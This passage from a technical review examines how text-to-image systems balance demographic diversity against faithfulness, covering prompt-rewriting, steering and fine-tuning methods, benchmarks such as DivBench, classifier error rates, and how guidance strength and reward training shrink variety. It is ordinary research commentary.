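A fourth measure, an F1 score that takes account of both missing and wrongly included groups, followed nearly the same pattern as involved accuracy.

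Wan and colleagues tested two diversity instructions. The first is to show people from diverse racial or gender groups. The second adds the condition that anyone can belong to the historical group, whatever their race or gender. The table gives the results for race in DALL-E 3, as percentages. Rows marked with a plus sign show remedies that the researchers combined with the instruction above them.

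| Prompt | Dominant accuracy | Involved accuracy | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 77.4 | 64.9 | 19.0 |
| First diversity instruction | 72.3 | 56.6 | 28.4 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 77.9 | 64.8 | 21.1 |
| + facts recalled by a language model | 80.0 | 66.1 | 22.0 |
| + facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 78.2 | 68.6 | 15.0 |
| Second diversity instruction | 72.2 | 56.4 | 31.0 |
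| + step-by-step reasoning | 79.1 | 62.9 | 23.5 |
| + facts recalled by a language model | 77.1 | 60.9 | 26.3 |
| + facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 81.1 | 69.5 | 14.4 |

On average, pictures were correct for about 4.5 of the seven racial groups without an added instruction and about 4 with either instruction. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.7% to 58.6% with the first instruction and 60.8% with the second.

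The instructions increased racial diversity for 54.7% of the historical groups, sometimes without reducing accuracy. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases, or about 35% of all the groups.

The starting score of 64.9% is low, perhaps partly because the face-reading software can add a whole racial group to a picture by misreading one face. The score also may not represent DALL-E 3 without any intervention, because the model rewrote prompts automatically when Urman and colleagues used it through OpenAI's programming interface, which Wan and colleagues had also used. The experiment may therefore have measured the drop in score from adding a second intervention to one that OpenAI had already built in.

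One could also object to calling these results unfaithful. Both instructions explicitly ask for diversity, so a model that draws a mixed group is in one sense following the prompt. If a user had typed those words, the picture would arguably be right. The experiment is more informative about products in which the company adds the words and the user never sees them.

### Why facts helped more than reasoning

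The three remedies used a language model to improve the prompt before DALL-E 3 generated an image. In the simplest, the researchers told the language model to think step by step. In the other two, which they call fact-augmented intervention, the language model added factual guidance to the prompt, based in one case on its stored knowledge of the group's make-up and in the other on relevant Wikipedia passages.

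For race, step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the accuracy that the instructions had cost. It even did better than recalled facts with the second instruction. But only retrieved facts raised involved accuracy well above its starting level, to about 69%. For gender, reasoning did much less. With the second instruction, involved accuracy fell from 78.4% to 69.7%. Reasoning brought it back only to 71.8%, while retrieved facts brought it to 79.3%. (The paper prints identical gender scores for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion with the first instruction, which looks like a copying error, so those scores are best left out.)

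Wan and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the goal of the reasoning. Even when the language model worked out that only men had taken part in an event, it could still plan an image with a different gender mix because the prompt called for diversity. Longer reasoning doesn't determine which of two conflicting instructions should take priority. The factual methods directed the model towards historical accuracy, so the facts were more likely to reach the image prompt.

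The comparison favours retrieval, however. The researchers used the same Wikipedia search, with GPT-4o interpreting the passages, to write the answer key and to help the image model. If Wikipedia or GPT-4o was wrong about a group, the mistake could appear in both the key and the picture. DoFaiR also contains no ordinary requests such as "a doctor", so it can't show whether adding facts would make a system too cautious about varying details the prompt leaves open.

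The method also needs an image model that can follow long instructions. The researchers could not test it on Stable Diffusion 2.0 because the longer prompts produced meaningless images.

### Instructions written for each prompt

Many newer image models use a language model to interpret the prompt. The developer gives this language model a system prompt, which is an instruction that applies to every request. In Qwen-Image, for example, the system prompt is an instruction to describe the colours, shapes, sizes and positions of things in the picture. It doesn't mention people, but *Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found that such instructions can still strengthen stereotypes. Removing the system prompts made the numerical representations of occupations less strongly associated with one gender.

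Adding words to a prompt can have a similar effect. When Park and colleagues had a language model add detail to occupation prompts, the model turned "a credit analyst" into a young woman in her late twenties and "a cab driver" into a man with a weathered face. If the model made the same choice each time, the longer prompt would fix a detail the user had left open.

The proposed remedy, FairPro, writes a new system prompt for each request. The language model identifies stereotypes that the user's prompt might produce and writes an instruction to counter them. The image generator stays the same. The extra step increased total generation time by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5.

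The table shows their results on 256 plain occupation prompts. The score measures how far gender, age, ethnicity and appearance were from equal shares, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap.

| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fairness instruction written without seeing the request | 0.880 | 0.872 |
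| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The general fairness instruction made both models worse. In another version, the language model received the request but no instruction to look for stereotypes, and the scores were 0.823 and 0.816. Including the request therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over the general instruction for Qwen-Image, but less than half for SANA1.5. Even with FairPro, both models stayed far from equal shares.

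Checking a request for stereotypes doesn't establish which details the user has fixed. Park and colleagues say that FairPro keeps whatever the user specified, and in their examples "a male art teacher" stays male. But the instruction they print for the language model is to look for stereotypes, a lack of diversity, and cultural or demographic assumptions. It doesn't include a requirement to keep what the user asked for. Given "a pope", a model could follow the instruction correctly and still treat the lack of women as a problem to fix.

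The main score cannot detect this kind of error because it leaves out any detail the prompt specifies. If FairPro turned a male art teacher into a woman, the gender score would not change. A general measure of how well pictures matched their prompts stayed at 0.277 for Qwen-Image and fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA1.5. That measure doesn't show which details were wrong. The test also had no historical prompts.

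*KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a rewriter with an explicit rule for fixed details. If a user asks for "a female nurse", the rewriter has to keep her female and vary only what the user left open. It works in a loop:

1. The system searches a collection of about 1,200 short statements about stereotypes, their opposites and cultural practices, and retrieves the five most relevant to the prompt.
2. GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt.
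3. GPT-4o, working from different instructions, scores the new version for bias, inclusiveness and cultural appropriateness.
4. A separate program measures how similar the new prompt is to the original. If both scores are high enough, the system sends the new version to the image model. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

The rule covers details the user states, but not those implied by an office or a historical period. The similarity check is unlikely to catch errors in implied details, because "a pope" and "a female pope" are similar phrases. If every attempt in the loop fails, the published procedure returns the last rewrite. Returning the user's own prompt would be safer.

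The researchers tested the system on occupation prompts. They measured racial variety by the effective number of groups, which would be 7 if all seven racial groups were equally common.

| Image model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Zimage | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
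| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |

(The paper also lists GPT-5-image, but its results are identical to those for GPT-Image-1 on every measure, so they can't count as separate evidence.)

The rewriting increased racial variety in the four models that had the least to begin with and reduced it in the other three. The paper attributes some of its worse results to conflicts with the models' own safety and diversity filters. Another possible cause is that the rewriter chooses a specific person. In the paper's example, it adds "male" and "middle-aged" to a prompt that specified neither. If the system uses that prompt for ten pictures, all ten will probably show a middle-aged man. To vary the pictures, the system would need to draw new values from the target distribution for each one.

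### When rewriting adds stereotypes

A rewriter adds settings and objects as well as people. Urman and colleagues built the WORLDVIEW benchmark to test how these additions differ between countries. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", on subjects including housing, work, politics and holidays. They adapted each prompt to 31 combinations of place and language by adding the place and translating the prompt into a language used there. With the original English prompts, this made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They sent these prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, whose APIs all return the rewritten prompt.

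In all three systems, naming the United States changed the rewritten prompts least. Naming other places often added a small set of clichés. Prompts about Finland gained snow and pine trees, even when they were about advertising or politics, and DALL-E 3 put a koala in the foreground of a picture of an Australian opposition politician. For Switzerland and the Nordic countries, 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten words most characteristic of the place.

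A stereotyped picture could still come from the image model, which might have drawn the koala even without the rewrite. To test this, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewrites to two other models, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, which don't rewrite prompts. Each model drew both versions with the same settings, so the main difference within each pair was the prompt's wording. A vision model then described every picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

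For prompts about the United Kingdom, the word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in 11.7% of the descriptions of Flux's pictures with the original prompts and 39.8% with the rewritten ones. For SDXL, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.9%. In Flux's pictures of Australia, deserts rose from 0% to 14.3%. India was a partial exception, because the image models produced clichés such as bindis and curry even from the original prompts. The rewriter added others, including marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

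This is good evidence that the rewriting step caused much of the stereotyping, at least for the rewriter tested, GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model the researchers had selected for GPT-Image. The main experiment covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. In a follow-up on Switzerland, the researchers separated the effect of rewriting from that of translation, and rewriting still added clichés such as lederhosen and fondue. They did not run the same experiment with the rewriters in DALL-E 3 or Imagen 4.

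A Union Jack doesn't contradict a request for a street in the United Kingdom, so each picture can be faithful to the prompt even if the set has too little variety. A company that adds a rewriter to show a wider range of people may reduce the variety of places in its pictures. Urman and colleagues did not measure how often rewriting overrides a fixed detail, so we can't tell from their results how common the female-pope error is.

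The problems with these rewriters suggest dividing the work into steps. A language model would first list the details that the request fixes, looking up facts when necessary. A random-number generator would then choose values for the open details from the target distribution, since language models tend to repeat the same few answers. The rewriter would add only those values, and a final check would compare its prompt with the list of fixed details. If the check failed, the system would use the original prompt. None of the studies in this section tested the whole sequence, but each step addresses a weakness that at least one of them found.

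### Steering the picture as it forms

A system can also leave the prompt alone and influence the picture while the model is removing noise. At each step, the model estimates what noise to remove. With ordinary classifier-free guidance, it makes one estimate using the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. Fair Diffusion, a method from 2023, adds another push. In simplified form, the estimate becomes

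u + s(p − u) + e(a − b)

Here u is the estimate without a prompt and p is the estimate with it. Estimates a and b use phrases such as "female person" and "male person", and s and e set the strength of each push. To show a man instead, the system swaps a and b. If it decides at random whether to swap them for each picture, a developer can aim for 50% women or any other share.

If e is too small, the push may not overcome the model's default, and if it is too large, the picture may become distorted or lose other details. Pushing toward "female person" may also change hair or clothing in ways that have little to do with the request. Even so, Fair Diffusion was the best of the three earlier methods in Nizam and Davis's comparison.

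If a developer applied the push to every prompt, it could override the word "pope" and produce a woman. Fair Diffusion avoids some of these errors by looking for occupations in the prompt and applying the push only when it finds one. This check leaves "my grandfather" alone, but the push would still apply to "a doctor at a London hospital in 1850". To avoid that, the system would need to consider the date and place, as a careful rewriter does.

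*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) takes a more specific approach, steering Qwen-Image with a stereotype and its opposite for each prompt. In the example pictures, the scene stayed the same while the depiction moved away from the stereotype. But the examples all come from neutral prompts, so they don't test what happens when the prompt specifies the detail being steered.

A system can also check the picture after generating it and steer only if needed. OpenAI did this in DALL-E 3 to reduce unwanted sexual content. When a classifier flagged a picture, the system generated it again, steering away from whatever had triggered the classifier. A diversity system could work the same way, but it would have to check a set of pictures together, because one picture of a male doctor isn't a mistake by itself.

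### Fine-tuning towards a target

The remaining option is to change the model's defaults by training it further. Smith and colleagues describe methods that change only a small part of the model. One, by Shen and others, uses the model to generate pictures of people, compares their mix with a target distribution, and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the difference. Another, Unified Concept Editing, calculates a direct change to the layers that connect words with parts of the picture. It can weaken the link between "doctor" and "man" without a long training run.

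The new default is part of the model, so a user who downloads it gets the target mix without a rewriter or extra words in the prompt. But the developer has to decide in advance which prompts should get that mix. A model trained to show equal numbers of men and women for "a doctor" may do the same for "a doctor in 1850", because both prompts contain the word "doctor".

The developer can build the equivalent of a context check into training by including both kinds of prompt, such as "a doctor" with a target of half men and half women, and "a pope" with a target of 100% men. Historical doctors would need their own examples. This could teach the model the distinction, but nobody can list every office and period in advance, so the developer would have to test prompts that were not in the training set. Correcting a mistake is also harder than with a rewriter, because the developer has to change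 the model again and check that nothing else got worse.

Some methods instead change the numerical form of the prompt to separate occupations from gender before the image model uses it. They can run into the same difficulty, because removing the biased association between "doctor" and men can also remove the association between "pope" and men, which reflects a fact about the office.

### Choosing a method

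The methods differ in who can use them and how easily anyone can notice a mistake.

| Method | Access needed | What the user can see | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words added to every prompt | The prompt only | Usually nothing | Varies fixed details, especially historical ones |
| Rewriting each prompt | The prompt and a language model | The new prompt, if the company shows it | Misses implied details, or adds the same cliché each time |
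| Rewriting with retrieved facts | The same, plus a reliable source | The new prompt and its sources, if the company shows them | Repeats errors in the source |
| New system prompt for each request | The image model's own instructions | Usually nothing | Treats a fixed detail as a stereotype |
| Steering during image formation | The model's internal calculations | Only the picture | Pushes too weakly, or changes other details |
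| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Only the picture | Applies a new default where the context rules it out |

For a company that already rewrites prompts, checked rewriting is the most practical place to start. The company can compare the old and new prompts before generating an image, and it can correct a bad rule without retraining the model. A developer with access to the weights might also fine-tune the model for common open prompts such as "a doctor", so the rewriter has less to change.

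Users could also help catch mistakes, but only if the company shows them the rewritten prompt. Urman and colleagues note that commercial systems typically make these prompts available to programmers but not on their websites, and that users usually can't turn the rewriting off. Programmers can lose access too. The researchers had planned to include xAI's image generator in their study, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty space in place of the rewritten prompt.

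## Testing for too little and too much variety

A test for both too little and too much variety needs some requests that leave a detail open and others that fix it. The tester also has to report results for each kind separately, because a system that varies everything will do well on the first kind and a system that varies nothing can do well on the second.

DivBench, which Friedrich and colleagues published in July 2025, contains 60 short descriptions of people. Twenty leave gender and race open, 20 fix gender, and 20 fix race. A detail counts as fixed if it follows from the meaning of the word ("actress"), an institutional or historical rule ("pope"), or a well-documented record ("president of the United States"). The image model being tested makes 100 pictures for each description. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, then labels the people in them as female or male and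 as African, East Asian, Indian or Western.

A few of the descriptions form pairs, such as "soldier" and "wehrmacht soldier", or "farmer" and "medieval european farmer". These pairs are especially useful because only the setting changes. If a system shows the same mix of people for both descriptions, the setting has had no effect.

### Precision, recall and proportions

DivBench scores the groups of people that appear in the pictures:

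Precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

Recall = correct groups shown / all groups that should appear

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision indicates too much variety, and low recall indicates too little. Suppose the pictures of "pope" show both men and women. Only men are correct, so precision is 1/2, but men do appear, so recall is 1. If the pictures of "CEO" show only men, precision is 1, but recall is 1/2 because women are missing. F1 is 0.67 in both cases.

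F1 therefore treats the two errors as equally bad. In a test of gender alone, with 20 open descriptions and 20 fixed ones, a system that never varied gender but always got the fixed ones right would average 0.83. So would a system that showed both genders every time. A builder who thinks a female pope is five times as bad as a missing female CEO needs to see precision and recall separately to tell these systems apart.

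Friedrich and colleagues also don't state how many of the 100 pictures must show a group before it counts as present. If one picture is enough, the score ignores proportions almost entirely. The table compares the score with total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between each group's actual and target shares and halves the result. The target is 100% men for popes and 50% men for CEOs.

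| Pictures | Precision | Recall | F1 | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope: 50 men, 50 women | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Pope: 99 men, 1 woman | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| CEO: 100 men | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| CEO: 99 men, 1 woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |

The last row resembles the output of a real system. When Balestri asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a human being" 400 times, 99.2% of the results were men and about three were women. Under a one-picture rule, those results have full recall. A sample of 100 pictures would have about a 53% chance of including a woman, so luck would largely decide whether recall was 1 or 1/2.

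A one-picture rule would also make precision very sensitive to labelling mistakes. If software mislabels 1.3% of men as women, a set of 100 pictures of male popes has a 73% chance of at least one being labelled a woman. Nearly every model in the DivBench study had high precision, so the study probably required more than one picture. Anyone reusing the test has to choose a threshold, and that choice affects every score.

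### What DivBench found

The study tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier: DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Adobe Firefly, two versions of Flux and four of Stable Diffusion. Most had high precision but low recall. Firefly had the highest recall and came first on F1, even though it changed fixed details more often than the others. DALL-E 3 came second, mainly because of its precision, so the two leading models had quite different faults.

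Friedrich and colleagues then tried three ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first was a simplified version of Fair Diffusion that steered each picture towards a random gender and race, whatever the prompt. It increased variety but also changed details that should have stayed fixed.

The other two methods first had a language model, Llama 3, complete a sentence about what gender and descent a face, such as a pope's, would have. They repeated this several times and took the majority answer. One method used the answer to steer only the details left open. The other wrote the attributes into the prompt and did best on precision, recall and F1, with higher recall than even Firefly.

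The gain in precision makes sense, because adding "male" to "pope" states a detail that the image model would otherwise have to infer. The result is good evidence that a system can improve on both goals at once. However, the sentence that Llama 3 completed covered exactly the two attributes that DivBench measures, and the researchers tried the method on only one image model. The scores can't show whether rewriting made other details, such as age or clothing, worse.

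### Tests of newer systems

Several studies from 2026 cover newer models, but they mostly test for too little variety. Balestri found that women made up 93.7% of the people drawn by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 29.4% of those drawn by GPT Image 1.5. Pooling the two gives 61.5%, which looks like a mild imbalance but is far from the figure for either model.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT Image 1.5 drew almost no women for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone". A tester who used only one of these phrases would have been wrong about which gender the model mostly drew for the other, so testing an open request requires several wordings.

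In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured the proportion of each racial group rather than whether it appeared at all. They generated 100 pictures for each of 50 occupations, 50 American places and 50 surnames, then calculated the total variation distance between the racial proportions in the pictures and US census figures. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

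Models that are similarly far from the census can make different errors. Imagen 4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%, and the software classified only 172 of its about 15,000 pictures as showing Black people. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, partly because it drew many Asian people, including for "a CEO". Mucher and colleagues point out that this is closer to the world's population, so a different target could have changed the ranking.

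A set of pictures can have a good mix of groups and still show people who look much the same, so Mucher and colleagues compared numerical descriptions of the faces. In all three models, faces classified as Black resembled one another more than faces in other groups did. Stable Diffusion had the widest range of skin tones but the most similar faces overall. Its pictures for "A person from Oakland" and "A person from Queens" included two faces with a similarity of 0.838, where 1 is the maximum.

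Combinations of attributes can also be underrepresented, which a test that scores gender and race separately could miss. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models released between 2023 and 2025. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, about a quarter of the share they calculated for an unbiased generator.

These three studies show that newer models still under-diversify. None of them tested whether the models also over-diversify by varying a detail that an office or historical setting fixes. A builder would have to run the DivBench prompts, or similar ones, on the current system to find out.

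### Disputed answers

A test can also penalise a model for correct output. DivBench lists "olympic medal winner" among the descriptions that fix race, although people of many races have won Olympic medals. A model that showed all four of DivBench's racial groups where the answer key allowed one would have a precision of 1/4 on that item. The race category has 20 items, so this would lower the category's average precision by almost 4 percentage points. "Roman legionary", "samurai" and "suffragette" are also disputable, and the four items together could lower the average by up to 15 points.

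Some of the open descriptions are doubtful cases too. DivBench calls for full variety for "sumo wrestler", but professional sumo in Japan is closed to women. A model that drew only men would get a lower recall score for a reasonable reading of the prompt. A tester can report the disputed cases separately from the clear ones, or give the disputed cases a target distribution that allows for exceptions.

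HistVis, the set of historical pictures by De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, has a less certain baseline because it relies on GPT-4o's estimates of who was plausibly present. By those estimates, FLUX.1 showed too many men even for cooking and dining, where the estimates were mostly women until the 20th century. For education in the 17th and 18th centuries, the pictures showed more women than men, while the estimates were mostly men.

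Each gap is the difference between one model's pictures and another model's estimates, and either could be wrong. The gender results are more credible than the racial ones, which the researchers couldn't check against historical statistics. The estimates would also be a poor basis for ranking a system that uses GPT-4o to rewrite prompts, because the same mistake could appear in both the pictures and the estimates, as with DoFaiR and Wikipedia.

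### Reading race and gender from generated faces

A person in a generated picture has no real ancestry or gender identity. Mucher and colleagues conclude that race in such pictures has no possible ground truth. A test can still measure how viewers perceive the faces, which is what matters if the concern is the effect on viewers, but they disagree about what they see.

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In Mucher and colleagues' sample of 300 pictures, two team members had a kappa of 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with the classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.463. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which covers pictures from a large training dataset, reports 0.654 between people and 0.638 between people and a classifier.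 Because people also disagree with each other, a better classifier could remove only part of the uncertainty.

The choice of categories matters too. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to judge the race of faces. The participants identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. The researchers merged these three groups into "Others". DivBench keeps "Indian" as a separate category and has no Latino or Middle Eastern one, so some of its racial labels are probably unreliable.

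LLaVA processes the whole picture, so a white cassock might lead it to label a female pope as male, which would hide the error the test is meant to detect. Cropping the picture to the face would reduce this risk.

Some checks suggest classifiers are very accurate. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three tools on 1,832 generated faces whose race or gender the prompt had specified. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, got race right 95% to 96% of the time and gender more than 99% of the time. The third tool, DeepFace, got race right 88% of the time and gender 93%. But this method assumes that the image model drew what the prompt specified, and a model may draw more stereotypical faces when a prompt names a group, which would make them easier to classify.

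*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic gender detectors with human labels on 6,000 pictures generated from prompts that didn't specify gender. FairFace, one of the detectors, was right for 98.69% of men but only 88.26% of women. In a set with equal numbers of men and women, it would label about 45% of the people as women.

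The difference is more serious for fixed details. A perfect set of actresses would appear to contain almost 12% men, while a perfect set of popes would appear to contain 1.3% women. The system would seem to over-diversify actresses much more than popes, purely because of the labels. A tester who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the overall share:

true share of women = (measured share − 0.013) / (0.883 − 0.013)

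The correction then changes a measured 45% to about 50%. It works only if the error rates apply to the new pictures, and it doesn't show which pictures the classifier got wrong.

In Lyu and colleagues' sample, an average of 12.48% of pictures had no usable label because they showed no person, several people or no clear face. A classifier that labels such pictures anyway adds noise, but an overly strict filter can be worse. One detector threw out 80.9% of the clear pictures and overstated one model's gender bias by 26.95%.

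Automatic race labels may be less reliable for historical prompts such as "wehrmacht soldier". In De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić's set, 73% to 82% of each model's pictures of the 1910s and 1930s were black and white. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) reports that DeepFace had trouble classifying race in greyscale images and leaned towards "White" for four of six occupations. With a lean like that, a test would miss some soldiers whose race the model had wrongly varied.

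A tester should also repeat the human check when the image model changes, because automatic scores and human ratings can move in opposite directions. Alvero and colleagues found this in a study of attractiveness rather than variety. From version 6 to version 8 of Midjourney, automatic scores suggested that generated faces were getting closer to photographs of real people, but the gap in human ratings grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

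### How many pictures to make

If a system gets a fixed detail wrong in 1% of its pictures, the chance that a set of 100 contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

A DivBench-sized sample would therefore miss the problem on that prompt more than a third of the time. With ten pictures, the number HistVis has for each activity and period, the chance of seeing an error is only about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 pictures. Finding no errors in 100 pictures rules out only error rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

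Open details need large samples for a different reason. If a model's true share of women is 50%, a set of 100 pictures will usually contain 40% to 60% women, and a set of 400 will usually contain 45% to 55%. In a set of ten, the share will miss 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić calculate over- and under-representation for each prompt before combining the results, so these chance differences don't cancel out. With ten pictures per prompt and one person in each picture, a model that matched a 50% estimate would still appear to over-represent women by about 6 points and under-represent them by about 6 points.

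Generating more pictures from the same prompts won't reveal problems with other prompts. Suppose a system wrongly varies gender for 5% of the offices and historical groups that users might name. A test with 20 such prompts has a 36% chance of missing every case where the system makes this mistake. Friedrich and colleagues deliberately chose a small set so that they could check each description carefully. That helps make the answer key accurate, but a builder should add prompts from the product's own users.

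The last step is to decide what counts as a pass. Smith and colleagues found that most studies name a target without setting a limit on how far a system may depart from it. They also cite Naik and Nushi, who found that the pictures for only 8 of 43 occupations fell within 5% of US workforce figures.

A limit like this has to account for sample size. If the limit is 5 percentage points and the target is half women, a model that matches the target perfectly will fail 27% of the time with 100 pictures but only about 4% of the time with 400.

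A builder could therefore require that each fixed prompt produce no wrong pictures in 300, and that each open prompt produce a share within 5 percentage points of the target in 400. Testing DivBench's 40 fixed prompts and 20 open ones this way would take 20,000 pictures, compared with 6,000 in the original test. Software would have to do most of the labelling, but at FairFace's error rate it would mislabel about four men as women in every 300 pictures of popes. People would need to check every picture the software marked as wrong, and a sample of the rest, before passing or failing the system.

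## What goes wrong when either goal is maximised as a score

Developers who can measure faithfulness and diversity can tune a system to raise its scores. Over-optimisation means raising a score so far that the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. A system tuned too far towards faithfulness settles details that the user left open. One tuned too far towards diversity changes details the user specified, or produces pictures that differ from one another but are distorted.

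### How guidance closes open details

Recall that classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference a prompt makes to the model's noise estimate:

guided estimate = (1 + w) × (estimate with the prompt) − w × (estimate without it)

At w = 0, the model uses only the estimate made with the prompt. Image software usually displays 1 + w, so the default of 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 corresponds to w = 6.5. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the method, warned that anyone who gains fidelity this way "must face the question of whether decreased diversity is acceptable".

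In an idealised version of guidance, the probability of each output is proportional to

P(X|T)^(1+w) / P(X)^w

where P(X|T) is the output's probability with the prompt and P(X) its probability without one. Suppose that a model with no extra guidance draws 70% men and 30% women for "an accountant". To keep the sum simple, assume that it draws men and women equally often when it has no prompt, that each gender counts as a single outcome, and that the sampler hits its target exactly. P(X) then cancels out, and at w = 2 the share of men is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%.

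The same arithmetic is useful when the prompt fixes the detail. A model that draws 90% male popes without guidance would draw 99.9% at w = 2. But the formula uses only probabilities, so it strengthens a habit from the training data in the same way as it strengthens a rule about who can be pope.

The result changes if the model draws one gender more often when it has no prompt. Suppose 55% of the people it draws for some occupation are women, compared with 62% when it has no prompt. At w = 2 the formula gives 41% women, so guidance turns a small female majority into a minority.

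*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of asymmetry in real models. It compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations with US workforce statistics, using four wordings of each prompt. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96.2% of cases for mostly male occupations but only 39.6% for mostly female ones. The break-even point was about 63% women, below which stronger guidance tended to add men. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a female bias in the pictures the model generates without a prompt, which matches the formula.

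The main experiment covered 33 occupations at five guidance settings. In FLUX.2, the share of women for each occupation varied across the settings by an average of 15.9 percentage points. The proposed remedy, StayFair, replaces the empty prompt in the guidance subtraction with one shifted towards a gender, and adjusts the shift until the lowest and highest settings give about the same share of women. This cut the variation to 8.4 points, while the score for matching the prompt barely changed, from 28.18 to 28.17. By that measure, about half the variation was unnecessary for faithfulness.

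StayFair doesn't remove the bias a model starts with. With StayFair, FLUX.2's share of women at the worst setting was still 36 points from half for an average occupation, down from 44.3. Developers who remove the starting bias can lose the benefit when a user changes the guidance. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned towards equal shares at the default setting, and its share of women varied by 19.3 points across the five settings.

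Actual samplers don't follow the idealised formula exactly. Under the assumptions above, an even split should stay even however strong the guidance. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested prompts that produced nearly even splits, such as a subject facing left or right, with 512 starting noises for each prompt. As they increased the guidance, the pictures shifted towards one of the two options. They could predict which one by removing the coarse structure from the starting noise and seeing what the model drew. The shift was limited, and some variety remained even under strong guidance, as their theory had predicted.

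Part of the loss of diversity comes from a mathematical term that standard guidance leaves out. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) shows that this term would push outputs apart and matters mainly in the early, noisy steps. The paper offers a sampling procedure that gets closer to the intended distribution.

Other methods change the starting noise. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that, in Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising the guidance setting from 3.5 to 7.5 reduced variety, and choosing better starting noise increased it at every setting in that range. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) chooses the starting noise for a whole batch together, because guidance suppresses less common outputs when a model generates each image separately.

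### How reward training turns small preferences into large ones

Developers often train a finished model further with reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. To stop the model from changing too much, developers usually subtract a penalty:

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A small β makes the penalty weak. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result for this objective by setting its derivative to zero for each output:

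new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the output's reward. Suppose the original model draws equal numbers of male and female doctors, and the reward model scores every picture of a man 0.1 higher than every picture of a woman. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a man by exp(2), or 7.4, and the 50/50 split becomes 88/12. Halving β to 0.025 makes it 98/2.

The reward model may have learned that preference from the photographs its raters happened to like, whether or not the request supports it. The reward model described earlier gave the number 42 a score 0.6 points higher than 6 as a random choice. With β at 0.05, training on that score would make 42 about 160,000 times as likely as 6 if the two had started out equally likely.

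*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps an output's probability above zero if it was above zero in the original model, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter. If one gender scored 0.5 higher and β were 0.05, the other gender would appear in about one picture in 22,000.

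According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each output's reward by its probability during training, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Rewards of 1.0 for male doctors and 0.9 for female doctors would then give a 53/47 split.

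Sampling pictures in proportion to their reward works well for details the prompt leaves open, but could produce errors in details the prompt fixes. If a picture of a female pope scored 0.5 and a picture of a male pope scored 1.0, a third of the popes would be women. To prevent this, a developer would have to give pictures with a wrong fixed detail a reward close to zero.

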